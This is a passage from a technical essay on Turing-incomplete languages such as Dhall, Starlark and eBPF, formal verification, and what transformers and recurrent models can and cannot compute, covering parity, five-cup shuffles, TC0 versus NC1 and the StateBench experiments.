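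These pieces are enough to imitate one step of a Turing machine. As in Siegelmann and Sontag's network, two stacks represent the tape, but each stack is a whole number instead of a fraction. A third number records the machine's state. LOOP can then repeat the step *N* times. It cannot repeat the step until the machine stops, so the programmer must supply a large enough *N*. This is rarely difficult. For an input of size *n*, the limit 2^(2^*n*) is easy to write in this language, and almost every algorithm in practical use finishes well within it. In general, any algorithm whose running time stays below some function the language can compute has a version in the language.

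The same fact explains why termination alone is worth so little. Starlark accepts this program:

```
def wait():
    for a in range(1000000000):
        for b in range(1000000000):
            for c in range(1000000000):
                pass
```

It runs the inner loop 10²⁷ times. At a billion iterations per second, that takes about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

Removing `range` does not help much. In *Turing Incomplete Languages* (2020), Neil Mitchell points out that a function which doubles the length of a list gives 1,024 items after ten calls, and more items than there are atoms in the universe after 273. A reader of the post showed how to do this with less code. If each new function calls the previous one twice, ten one-line definitions multiply the length of a list by 2^512. Dhall allows even faster growth. In *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness*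 (Haskell for all, 2020), Gonzalez gives a Dhall version of the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows every function that matklad's language can compute.

### Which restriction delivers which benefit

Gonzalez concedes in a 2020 post that the lack of Turing-completeness guarantees little by itself, but values it partly because a designer must get other things right to achieve it, and partly for what it signals to Dhall's intended users. matklad likewise thinks that "not Turing-complete" has become a rallying cry for a set of useful properties that lack a catchy name. Adam Vartanian, a software engineer at Google, recommends such languages in Increment's *It doesn’t have to be Turing complete to be useful* (2018), but warns that not all of the benefits follow from the definition. This section considers four of them separately.

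Banning recursion and unbounded loops guarantees termination, but a general-purpose language can achieve nearly the same with a step counter that aborts the program after, say, a billion steps. In Dhall, termination also lets the interpreter safely simplify a function before anyone calls it, because every expression has a final value. In a Turing-complete language, this simplification might never finish. Dhall's interpreter reduces a function whose body is 10 × 10 to one whose body is 100, and it can reduce a complicated set of functions and imports to plain data that a person can read. It can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the simplified result. An import that carries such a hash still works after someone edits a comment in the imported file, but fails if the file's meaning has changed.

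Bounding running time requires a different restriction. According to matklad, either the language must be so simple that the work is obviously proportional to the size of the input, as with a finite-state machine, which takes one step per symbol, or the interpreter must count steps and stop at a limit. Starlark is already total, but people who run it have added step counters. Bazel can optionally limit the number of steps for each build file. When its developers introduced this option, their usual benchmark needed a limit of at least 4.2 million steps, and some files in Google's own code took more than 500 million. Drone, an automated build and test service, stops Starlark configurations after 50,000 steps unless the administrator changes the setting.

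Whether a language allows side effects is independent of whether it allows loops. A program without loops can delete a disk if the language has a command for it, and an application can run a Turing-complete language with no access to the outside world. Starlark code in Bazel cannot reach the file system, the network or the clock because Bazel offers no function for doing so. Other applications that embed Starlark may add their own functions, which Google's specification notes can have side effects. Dhall can import from web addresses and environment variables, so the same file may give different results on different days unless its imports carry hashes.

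For verification, the most important benefit is static analysis, which means proving facts about a program without running it. *Programming languages shouldn't and needn't be Turing complete*, a 2020 workshop talk, argued that practical languages should avoid Turing completeness to improve verification, security and automated testing. Guaranteed termination alone does not bring these improvements. For any Turing machine *a*, one can write a program in matklad's language that receives a number *n*, simulates *a* for *n* steps, and outputs DELETE if *a* has stopped by then and OK otherwise. This program terminates on every input, but determining whether it ever outputs DELETE requires determining whether *a* ever stops, which is the halting problem.

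Dhall's own checks stay well inside this limit. A programmer can assert that two expressions are equal, and the type checker accepts this if both simplify to the same form. It accepts that *n* + 0 equals *n* for every *n*, but rejects the true assertion that *n* + *n* is always even because the interpreter has no rule for simplifying it. Much weaker languages allow much stronger analysis. Vartanian's example is the regular expression, a search pattern from which a tool can generate matching and non-matching strings. Amazon's access-control language Cedar, which has no loops, is another example.

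The history of DAML, a language for financial contracts, shows how people can credit the wrong restriction for making programs easier to analyse. In 2016 its makers announced that they had kept it below Turing-completeness for this purpose. By 2020 its manual was recommending recursion, and a reply in *Is Daml Turing Complete?* confirms that current versions are Turing-complete. In the comments on *Turing Incomplete Languages*, a former colleague of Mitchell's explained that the original purpose was a tool to prove that no contract could cause an authorisation error while running. Mitchell replied that recursion had never been a problem for this tool. The tool ignored most of the data and checked only which statements a program could reach, and recursion makes no new statements reachable.

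### Knowing what a task will read

Build tools offer a clearer example of a property that depends on a program's form, not on whether it terminates. To order tasks, or skip those whose inputs have not changed, a tool needs a list of the files each task reads. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2018) examines when a tool can get this list without running the task.

"Build Systems à la Carte" models a task as a function that obtains other values only through an operation called *fetch*. A task is applicative if the values it has fetched cannot influence what it fetches next, as in a spreadsheet cell that adds A1 and A2. A task is monadic if fetched values can influence later fetches. For example, the spreadsheet formula INDIRECT("A" & C1) looks up a row number in C1 and then reads that row of column A, so nobody knows which cell it will read until C1 has a value.

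For an applicative task, the tool can collect the complete list of names without doing any of the work, by replacing *fetch* with a dummy that records each name and returns no value. This fails for a monadic task, which needs a real value before it can choose its next request, so the tool can only record what the task fetches while it runs. The classic build tool Make works with applicative tasks, while Excel must handle monadic ones.

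Whether a task's dependencies can be listed in advance does not depend on whether the task terminates. The INDIRECT formula always terminates, yet its dependencies are unknown in advance. A task could also fetch A1 and A2 and then loop forever on the two numbers, and the dummy would still produce the correct list of dependencies.

### The price in theory

Every total language leaves out some function that a Turing machine computes without ever looping. One such function is the interpreter for the language itself. Suppose a total language contained a program eval(*p*, *x*), which runs the program with text *p* on the input *x*. Then it would also contain

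d(*x*) = eval(*x*, *x*) + 1

Running d on its own text, *q*, gives d(*q*) = eval(*q*, *q*) + 1. But eval(*q*, *q*) is by definition d(*q*), so d(*q*) would be one larger than itself. A Turing-complete language avoids the contradiction because d(*q*) never returns.

The argument assumes that a program's text can also serve as its input, which is not always true. In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (2016), Brown and Palsberg constructed a self-interpreter for Fω, the total language that Dhall's type system is based on. In their encoding, the type of a program's code includes the program's own type, so the code of a function from numbers to numbers is not itself a number, and the type checker rejects eval(*x*, *x*). For everyday purposes, even a language like matklad's can replace a self-interpreter with an interpreter that also takes a step limit as input.

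Programs in a total language may also have to be longer than general programs, and Blum proved in *On the Size of Machines* (1967) that no computable function limits how much longer. For any computable *f*, however fast it grows, there is a function that the total language can compute and that has a general program of some length *s*, but every program for it in the total language is longer than *f*(*s*).

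The proof uses the same trick as before. The general program contains an interpreter for the total language, the code for *f*, and the number *s*. It lists all total programs of length up to *f*(*s*). On input *k*, it runs the *k*-th program in the list on *k* and adds one to the result, or outputs 0 if *k* is beyond the end of the list. Its output therefore differs from that of every listed program on at least one input. A longer total program can compute the same function by storing the finitely many non-zero answers in a table. The general program fits into *s* symbols once *s* is large enough, because only the digits of *s* take up more room as *s* grows.

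If a short total program can compute a limit on a general program's running time, matklad's method gives a total version only a little longer than the two programs combined. In a language with loops like these, the enormous gaps in length can therefore arise only for programs that run too long to be practical. Weaker formalisms can need much longer descriptions even for quick computations, as finite automata do compared with transformers.

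### The price in practice

Programmers complain that banning recursion makes ordinary code harder to write. Mitchell writes that he has worked on three languages that banned recursion and unbounded loops, and that all three later added recursion, which made programs simpler. Without it, he had to write sorting and tree-searching code using an explicit stack and a loop with a safe upper limit. This code was hard to read and sometimes slow. Quicksort, for example, usually takes about *n* log *n* steps to sort *n* items, but about *n*² in the worst case. If the language requires a list with *n*² entries to control the loop, every run takes time and memory proportional to *n*².

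One reader objected that a loop can stop early and that the list need not exist in full. Mitchell replied that this was true of only one of his three languages. The reader also pointed to proof languages such as Coq and Agda, which allow recursion as long as each call receives a smaller piece of the input. Mitchell agreed that these are a different case. Their termination checkers accept the `factorial` that Dhall rejects, provided the programmer writes it so that the checker can verify that the number shrinks.

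A Dhall user makes similar complaints in *Config languages (and Dhall)*, an April 2026 post on a Haskell forum. The user says that the bans on recursion and on comparing text severely limit the language, and dislikes having to spell out types for basic operations and getting syntax errors reported at the wrong end of a long file. The user praises the web imports and the lack of side effects, but advises toolmakers to accept plain JSON and let people generate it however they like. Only some of these complaints stem from the termination guarantee. Comparing two strings always terminates, but Gonzalez left it out to keep configuration files simple.

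### eBPF in the Linux kernel

eBPF is probably the largest trial of a restricted language. It is a format for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Companies use it to filter network traffic and monitor servers. A mistake in kernel code can crash the machine or give an attacker control of it, so the kernel checks every eBPF program before running it.

The kernel's verifier does this by going through the program instruction by instruction and following both sides of each branch. For each register, a storage slot for one value, it records whether the value is a number or a memory address and what range it must lie in. Suppose a program reads byte *i* of a 64-byte buffer. If the read comes after a test that *i* is at least 0 and below 64, the recorded range is 0 to 63, and the verifier accepts the read. Without the test, it rejects the program. To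 save time, the verifier stops following a path when it reaches a point already checked under conditions at least as general.

At first, eBPF programs could not jump backwards, so they could not loop, and they were limited to 4,096 instructions. In 2019 Linux raised the limit for privileged users to a million instructions, counted over all the paths that the verifier examines, and began to accept loops that the verifier can trace to the end, one iteration at a time. The verifier is meant to be sound but is far from complete, so programmers often have to rearrange a safe program until the verifier accepts it.

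In practice, bugs have made the verifier unsound several times. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found an error in how it tracked the ranges of 32-bit numbers. A program could hold a value outside the recorded range, and an ordinary user could exploit this to read and write kernel memory. Researchers found a closely related error in 2021. Since 2022, Linux's default settings have stopped ordinary users from loading eBPF programs, so most systems no longer depend on the verifier alone to keep out a hostile user.

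*Kernel Extension Verification Is Untenable* (Jia et al., 2023) argues that patching the verifier will not be enough. The verifier has become large and complicated, and eBPF programs call helper functions, written in ordinary C, whose code it doesn't check. One helper runs a piece of code up to about 8.4 million times. Three nested calls to it allow 6 × 10²⁰ rounds, which would take nearly 19,000 years at a nanosecond each. The paper recommends writing kernel extensions in Rust, a safe general-purpose language, and stopping runaway programs at run time. Linux has moved some way towards run-time limits. In 2024 it gained an instruction for loops that end when a hidden counter runs out. A 2020 comment under Mitchell's post had predicted a change of this kind.

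The bugs show that a guarantee about every program in a language depends on the checker being correct, and eBPF's checker grew more complicated each time its developers relaxed the language. Restriction was still useful, because without a verifier any mistake in a kernel extension could corrupt memory.

### Proving one program at a time

The alternative is to keep the full language and prove each important program correct. Rice's theorem does not rule this out. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code does only what a formal specification allows. The kernel therefore never uses an invalid memory address, and every system call terminates, even though C allows endless loops. The proof assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

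This took about 20 person-years, even though the team used only part of C. They avoided function pointers, `goto` and taking the address of a local variable, because these make it hard to tell which code will run next or which data it will change. These restrictions shortened the proof, and none of them banned loops.

Few projects could put in that much effort, which was a strong argument for restricting languages instead, but AI has weakened that argument. In October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic announced a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. The properties are narrower than those proved for seL4. For example, single-threaded test programs built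 from a library for RISC-V processors were proved not to crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. But the libraries' developers had not written them in a restricted language for the sake of the proofs.

Restricting programs and proving them safe have worked under much the same conditions. The source code was readable, so a person or a tool could find out why a program was safe. The restrictions were simple rules about the form of the code, such as "no backward jumps" or "no function pointers", which a tool can check without working out what the program does. The property to be guaranteed was precise, such as that every memory access stays inside its buffer or that a task reads only the files on a given list. A transformer without chain of thought meets a simple rule of form, because its number of layers is fixed, and the DELETE rule is a precise property. But the transformer's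 weights contain no readable line, such as a test that *i* is below 64, that would show why it is safe.

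## What restricted models cannot compute, and how much it matters

Restricted sequence models can lose much more computing power than total programming languages, which can still express almost every practical algorithm. Some transformers cannot tell whether a text contains an odd number of CONFIRMs, a task called parity that a two-state automaton can do. Parity and a harder task, tracking five cups while somebody shuffles them, together give a good idea of how powerful a given kind of model is.

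### Parity and the weakest transformers

The parity task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. An automaton flips between *even* and *odd* at every 1 and ignores every 0, so on 1 0 1 1 it passes through odd, odd, even and odd. A transformer has to work out the answer from all positions at once, in a fixed number of layers, because it has no running state to flip.

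In a transformer with unique hard attention, each head copies the vector at the single highest-scoring position. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how theorists translate such a model into a circuit by building a small circuit for each part of each layer and joining them together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has constant depth. It needs only NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. AC0 is the class of problems that polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits with these gates can solve, so the model can solve only problems in AC0. The same limit applies to softmax transformers with fixed precision.

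Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that parity lies outside AC0. They fixed most of a circuit's input bits at random. If the circuit reads a million bits, an AND gate that reads thousands of them almost certainly receives a 0 among the fixed bits, so it outputs 0 whatever the remaining bits are. Similarly, a large OR gate almost certainly receives a 1 and outputs 1. The gates that still matter read only a few free bits each, so the bottom two layers can be rewritten in the opposite order and one of them merged with the layer above. Each round of fixing therefore removes a layer. After a constant number of rounds, the circuit's output no longer depends on most of the bits that are still free, but the parity changes whenever any one of them changes.

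Many transformers fall well short of AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that unique-hard-attention decoders without position codes recognise exactly the star-free languages. To place other models, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking, which means working out the current state of something from a sequence of updates, into four levels. The levels correspond to the kinds of assignment that a program would need, and each level includes the ones above it in this table:

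| Level | Typical assignment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once ("r-trivial") | `let x = 4` | Has CONFIRM appeared? |
| Overwriting ("aperiodic", the star-free languages) | `x = 4`, and later `x = 2` | Which came last, CONFIRM or REVOKE? |
| Self-reference ("soluble") | `x = x + 5`, modulo some number | Is the number of CONFIRMs odd? |
| Reference to other variables (all regular languages) | `x, y = y, x` | Where is each cup after a shuffle? |

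A softmax transformer with fixed precision and no position codes can handle exactly the first level. Even this model can follow the DELETE rule, which needs only a write-once flag. But suppose the user can withdraw a confirmation by writing REVOKE, so that only the latest CONFIRM or REVOKE counts. The model's layers can detect a REVOKE after a CONFIRM, or another CONFIRM after that, but they can track only a limited number of alternations. Beyond that number, the model cannot determine which word came last. This limit depends on how the hardware adds numbers, because the same architecture can solve some second-level tasks if floating-point numbers are added from left to right, as is common.

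Counting the 1s in its input makes it possible for a transformer to compute parity. An attention head that gives every position the same weight outputs the average of the bits. For 1 0 1 1 the average is 3/4, and multiplying by the length gives 3, which is odd. For *n* bits the average has *n* + 1 possible values. A fixed number of binary digits cannot distinguish them all when *n* is large, but about log *n* digits can. Finding the remainder from the count takes extra work because a transformer has no operation for division. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* gives a construction with eight layers of averaging hard attention that finds the remainder modulo any prime number.

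Adding majority gates to AC0 circuits lets them count, and the resulting class is TC0. To compute parity, a circuit tests in parallel, for every *k*, whether the input has at least *k* ones. The number of ones is odd if, for some odd *k*, the test for *k* succeeds and the test for *k* + 1 fails. Majority gates also allow the gate-by-gate translation of a transformer to handle averages, so every log-precision transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta add that this limit is essentially tight, because such transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors may grow with the input.

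### Five shuffled cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Somebody swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5, then those in positions 1 and 2:

ABCDE → CBADE → CBEDA → BCEDA

If the second swap had come before the first, the result would have been BEADC. Because the order matters, counting how often each kind of swap occurred does not give the answer, whereas counting the 1s is enough for parity.

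Theorists call this task the word problem for S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. An automaton with 120 states can solve it. So can a fairly shallow circuit that combines the updates in pairs, round by round, as a computer does when it trains a state-space model. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 updates. Each combination takes a circuit of fixed size, so the depth is proportional to log *n*, and the task is in NC1.

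Tracking five cups as they are shuffled is also as hard as any other problem in NC1. In 1986 David Barrington showed how to translate every circuit of logarithmic depth into instructions for shuffling five cups. Each gate becomes a list of moves, and each move depends on only one input bit ("if bit 7 is 1, rearrange the cups like this"). The list as a whole moves all five cups round in one fixed cycle if the gate outputs 1, and leaves every cup where it was if the gate outputs 0.

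The list for an input bit is a single move. For a NOT gate, we append a move that undoes the cycle, so that the cups now return to their places when the original gate outputs 1 and move when it outputs 0. For an AND gate whose two inputs have the lists P and Q, the new list is

P, then Q, then P undone, then Q undone

If the first input is 0, P does nothing, and Q and "Q undone" cancel out. If the second input is 0, the same happens with the roles reversed. If both are 1, the shuffles need not cancel, because their order matters. For example, let P move every cup one place to the right and the last cup to the front. Let Q move the cup in position 1 to position 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1. The combined list then moves 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 to 1. This is again a cycle of all five cups, so the next gate can use it, after relabelling the positions if it needs a different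 cycle. OR gates can be made from AND and NOT gates.

Each AND gate produces a list at most four times as long as the longer of its two input lists. A circuit of depth 2 log₂ *n* therefore becomes a list of roughly *n*⁴ moves, which is polynomial in *n*. Anything that can follow the cups can solve every problem in NC1, so the task is NC1-complete.

The trick fails with four cups because combining rearrangements of four objects in this way gives simpler and simpler results, until only "do nothing" is left. Mathematicians call a group of rearrangements with this property soluble, which gives the third level of the table its name. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that log-precision transformers with averaging hard attention can solve every task on that level, so they can follow four cups through a shuffle of any length.

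If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision could track five cups through any sequence of swaps, then TC0 circuits could too. By Barrington's theorem, TC0 circuits could then solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no choice of weights lets such a transformer track the cups. The same is true of evaluating logical formulas and following a chess game in certain notations.

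### Whether TC0 differs from NC1

The limit on five cups therefore depends on a conjecture, though some papers, such as *M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026), state the limit without mentioning this. The limit on parity for AC0 models does not depend on a conjecture.

The conjecture still appears to be open as of December 2026. An online catalogue of open problems listed it as open in its entry *TC0 wires*, last checked on 10 August 2026, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, from November, still treats it as an assumption. AI systems settled many other questions in complexity theory that autumn. For example, on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. That theorem is about circuits that add and multiply numbers, and it doesn't separate TC0 from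 NC1, which are classes of circuits on bits.

OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication gives a lower bound on the size of certain networks that check whether all items in a list are different. The bound grows faster than the length of the input. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself, a website that audits AI-generated proofs, published a computer-checked translation of this bound to Boolean circuits in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). The bound cannot by itself show that TC0 is weaker than NC1, because a constant-depth circuit can easily solve this problem by comparing all pairs of items at once.

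*TC0 wires* explains what kind of lower bound would be enough to prove that TC0 ≠ NC1. Computing the parity of *n* bits with a depth-*d* circuit of majority-type gates takes at least about *n*^(1 + *c*^(−*d*)) connections between gates, where *c* is about 2.41. For a million bits and depth 5, this is about 1.2 million connections, hardly more than one per bit. A bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem would be enough if it held for every *c* above 1 and all large enough depths. With *c* = 1.1, the bound for a million bits and depth 5 would be about 5 billion connections.

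One obstacle is that TC0 circuits seem able to compute functions whose outputs look random. If a common type of lower-bound proof worked against TC0, it would also provide a way to tell these functions from truly random ones. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP use diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson thinks diagonalisation should let them avoid the corresponding obstacle for algebraic circuits.

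Conjectures of this kind can turn out to be false. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption about 3-SAT described earlier. Aaronson then lowered his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the argument that transformers cannot follow five cups would no longer hold.

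Some limits on log-precision transformers would survive even then. TC0 problems need only logarithmic memory, and some PSPACE problems provably need more. One of these is deciding whether any string satisfies a given temporal-logic formula, so no fixed-depth transformer can do this for every formula. Decoders face a further limit because each position can draw only on earlier ones, while in an encoder it can draw on the whole input. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that decoders without chain of thought are provably weaker than encoders. Proving similar limits for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

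### Linear recurrence

State-space models such as Mamba do no better with the cups, even though they pass information along from token to token. The matrix that updates their state is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and no two numbers mix. After *n* steps, each number is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by all the multipliers that came after it. TC0 circuits can multiply and add *n* numbers, so they can compute the final state directly. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal used this idea in 2024 to show that these models are in TC0. Unlike ordinary multiplication, a shuffle gives a result that depends on the order of its steps.

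A diagonal model can compute parity with a single number that starts at 1 and gets multiplied by −1 at every 1 in the input. But the usual multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so they can shrink a number but cannot make it alternate. Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that no linear recurrent network can compute parity if its update matrices have only non-negative eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction. For a diagonal matrix, the eigenvalues are the multipliers.)

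The proof assumes exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* gets round it by using rounding. At every 1 in the input, the network multiplies its state by the matrix

(0.36 0.48)
(0.48 0.64)

whose eigenvalues are 0 and 1, and rounds every product to two decimal places. Starting from (0.12, 0.15), the first number becomes 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11 and the second 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. The next 1 turns them into 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so the state is back where it started. With exact arithmetic, the state would stop changing after the first step. The researchers found their constructions with help from two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. For verification, the example is a warning that a theorem about exact numbers may be false of the same network on a real chip.

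Following five cups takes a matrix that mixes the numbers in the state. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that several recent large models combine with attention, multiplies its state by a matrix of the form I − β**kk**ᵀ. Here I is the matrix that changes nothing, **k** is a vector of length 1 computed from the current token, and β is a number that controls the strength of the update. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, work out what happens to two numbers when **k** = (1, −1)/√2:

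| β | Matrix | Effect on (*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ ½ / ½ ½ | Both become their average |
| 2 | 0 1 / 1 0 | They swap places |

The original design keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can mix the entries for two cups but cannot swap them in this way. Allowing β up to 2 makes an eigenvalue of −1 possible, so a state with five entries can track the cups with one multiplication per swap. With this change, even a fixed-precision Gated DeltaNet can recognise every regular language. Training remains parallel because a computer can still combine the matrices in pairs.

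Older recurrent networks such as the GRU, which apply a non-linear function at each step, can also recognise every regular language, but they are slow to train.

None of these recurrent models can store more than fits into its state, and this limit does not depend on any unproven conjecture. Suppose the state holds 16,000 bits and the input begins with a list of 20,000 bits. There are more possible lists than possible states, so two different lists must leave the model in the same state. If the input then specifies a position where these lists differ, and the model must output the bit at that position, it gives the wrong answer for one of them. A transformer can attend to the right position, but this takes a lot of memory. Merrill and colleagues calculate that a full attention layer stores 512 MiB for a text of 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 MiB for a text of any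 length.

Models that mix recurrent and attention layers can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. In one such problem, the input is a list of bits, five variables that each point to a place in the list, and a long series of swaps between the variables. The task is to output the bit that the first variable points to after the swaps. A recurrent layer can track the variables, and an attention layer can then look up the bit. Merrill and colleagues prove that no purely recurrent model can do this, and that no transformer can if TC0 ≠ NC1.

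They also prove that such hybrids can solve every problem in NC1 if the input comes with enough blank tokens as working space. The attention layers use Barrington's theorem to turn the problem into a sequence of shuffles of five objects, and the recurrent layers track where each object ends up. Transformers with the same blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

### More layers and written steps

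Another remedy is to let the number of layers grow with the input. A transformer with about log *n* layers can follow five cups through *n* updates by combining the updates in pairs, round by round. If each round took four layers, a model with 40 layers could complete ten rounds and handle 1,024 updates. The length at which a particular model must fail therefore depends on how many layers it has and how well it uses them, and can't be worked out from the limit on fixed-depth transformers alone.

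Chain of thought provides the extra steps without extra layers. To follow the cups, the model writes the new arrangement after each swap. Each step needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap, which a few layers can find and combine.

A log-precision model that writes about log *n* steps stays inside TC0, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, writing ten tokens does not help it track a thousand swaps. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that at constant precision, such a model stays inside the smaller class AC0. A number of steps proportional to *n* is enough for every problem that a program can solve in linear time, including tracking five cups. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit, which is among the hardest problems in P, may take more steps, though still polynomially many. All of this assumes that the model writes each step correctly.

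### What models learn in training

Even when a theorem shows that suitable weights exist, training may not find them, or it may find weights that work only on inputs about as long as the training examples. A trained model's failure therefore does not by itself show that the architecture is too weak.

Mishra and colleagues tested this with rearrangements of three objects, a soluble task that TC0 can handle. They trained four recurrent models on sequences of 128 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 512. A Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues didn't learn the task at all. Some network of this type can provably do it, though perhaps only with more layers, since one layer performs a single reflection per token and rotating three objects takes two. Gated DeltaProduct, a variant that performs two reflections per token, was almost perfect up to length 256 and then got worse. The GRU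 and the researchers' own non-linear network, M²RNN, stayed at or above 99.5% up to length 512.

The largest recent experiment uses StateBench, a set of synthetic problems published with *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* in November 2026. Each problem sets starting values for several variables and then makes a series of assignments. The researchers generate a problem with swaps and turn it into three easier versions by changing only the assignments. For the self-reference level, a swap becomes an addition that gives the same result. For the overwriting level, it becomes a direct assignment of the value, and for the write-once level, the variable always receives its original value. All four versions therefore have the same number of variables and the same layout.

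They trained models with 275 million parameters on 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000:

| Architecture | Write-once and overwriting | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position codes | Learned, but fails immediately beyond the training lengths | Not fully learned even at the training lengths |
| Transformer with rotary position codes | Learned, and holds to about 10 times the training length | Not fully learned even at the training lengths |
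| Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | Perfect up to 64,000 | Learned, but fails immediately beyond the training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Perfect up to 64,000 | Learned, and holds to about 10 times the training length |

Hybrids performed much like the recurrent layers they contain. Both versions of Gated DeltaNet also solved self-reference problems perfectly at lengths up to 64,000, while the transformers failed beyond their training lengths.

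The transformers' failure on long write-once problems cannot be due to a lack of expressive power, because in theory even the weakest transformers can solve them. The transformers learned a method that worked only up to a certain length. Their failure on swaps fits the theory better, but the theory only rules out a single transformer that works for every length, so it does not predict failure at such short lengths.

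The Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues unexpectedly succeeded on self-reference problems, which earlier theory had suggested it couldn't represent. It can represent all tasks on the overwriting level and some beyond it, but its exact place in the hierarchy is still unknown.

In an earlier experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained the same linear recurrent network, without negative eigenvalues, to follow five values through swaps in short pieces of code. At 64 updates it was right 21% of the time, about the same as guessing, whereas the StateBench model learned swaps perfectly at lengths up to 256. The training data and procedures differed, so the earlier failure probably came from training rather than the architecture. With negative eigenvalues, both the recurrent network and the hybrid were almost perfect at every length Merrill and colleagues tested, while the transformer quickly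 got worse.

When the task was to swap variables and then look up a bit, the hybrid with negative eigenvalues kept its accuracy near 100%. The hybrid without them fell to 57% at 128 swaps, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The transformer and the hybrid handled lookup alone easily, but the recurrent network's accuracy dropped from 83% on lists of 64 bits to 68% on lists of 128.

Ordinary language training does not seem to teach these skills. Olmo 3 is a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and Olmo Hybrid is a model of the same size that replaces three quarters of the layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. Both did no better than chance on StateBench's five-option multiple-choice swap problems at every length, even with the best of six wordings for each model. Olmo Hybrid has layers that can swap two values exactly, so it probably failed because it never learned to use them for this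 task. Small models solved much easier write-once problems almost perfectly when the text presented them as "magic numbers" to memorise, but were close to guessing when it described the same problems as changes to spreadsheet cells.

### How much the limits matter in practice

One can object that limits on inputs of every length hardly matter for a model that is only given inputs of practical length. Such a model may have enough layers to track the swaps that occur in real text, and if not, it can write out its reasoning or run a program. On this view, designers could restrict a model to TC0 with little noticeable loss.

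Comparing Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3 gives this view mixed support. After training on the same kind of data, up to 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid was clearly better. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. On a test of finding and following facts in texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but the gap shrank from about 14 points to 6 when both models used the same method to extend their context windows. Based on smaller training runs, Merrill and colleagues predict that a transformer needs 1.3 times as much data as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion.

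Their explanation is that predicting text involves many small tasks. A model learns a task from fewer examples if its architecture can represent the task exactly; otherwise it has to memorise many separate cases. But hybrids without negative eigenvalues improved with scale at almost the same rate, even though they did much worse on the swap tasks. So the advantage may come from something other than state tracking, and the link between greater expressive power and better learning remains a hypothesis.

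Mishra and colleagues offer another reason for doubt. Non-linear recurrent networks were long worse at language than less expressive linear ones, which they attribute mainly to the size of the state. Their M²RNN uses a matrix as its state instead of a vector. In a 7-billion-parameter hybrid model, M²RNN layers predicted text slightly better than Gated DeltaNet layers, with a state a third as large. Replacing a single recurrent layer with M²RNN brought a similar gain and slowed training by at most 6%. The experiments do not separate the benefit of non-linearity from that of the other design choices.

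The best reply to the objection is that the failures on StateBench begin at short lengths. Transformers trained specifically on swaps did not master even 8 to 256 assignments. The researchers also tested four commercial models released in September 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna). All four did well on write-once and overwriting problems, but their accuracy on self-reference and swap problems fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, which is shorter than many codebases. The paper describes these as reasoning models, and a model that can write out enough steps is not confined to TC0. Their failures are therefore evidence that long state tracking is hard to do reliably, not that fixed depth makes it impossible.

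Real programs also seem to need the harder kinds of state tracking. The StateBench researchers measured a computation's sensitivity, the share of its steps at which changing a variable could affect the final output. The median was 0.08 for write-once and overwriting problems, and about 0.75 for the other two levels. In CruxEval, a test of understanding short Python functions, many programs had very high sensitivity and many had very low. High sensitivity is only indirect evidence that a program needs modular counting or swaps, but it suggests that a good share of ordinary code requires harder state tracking than overwriting variables.

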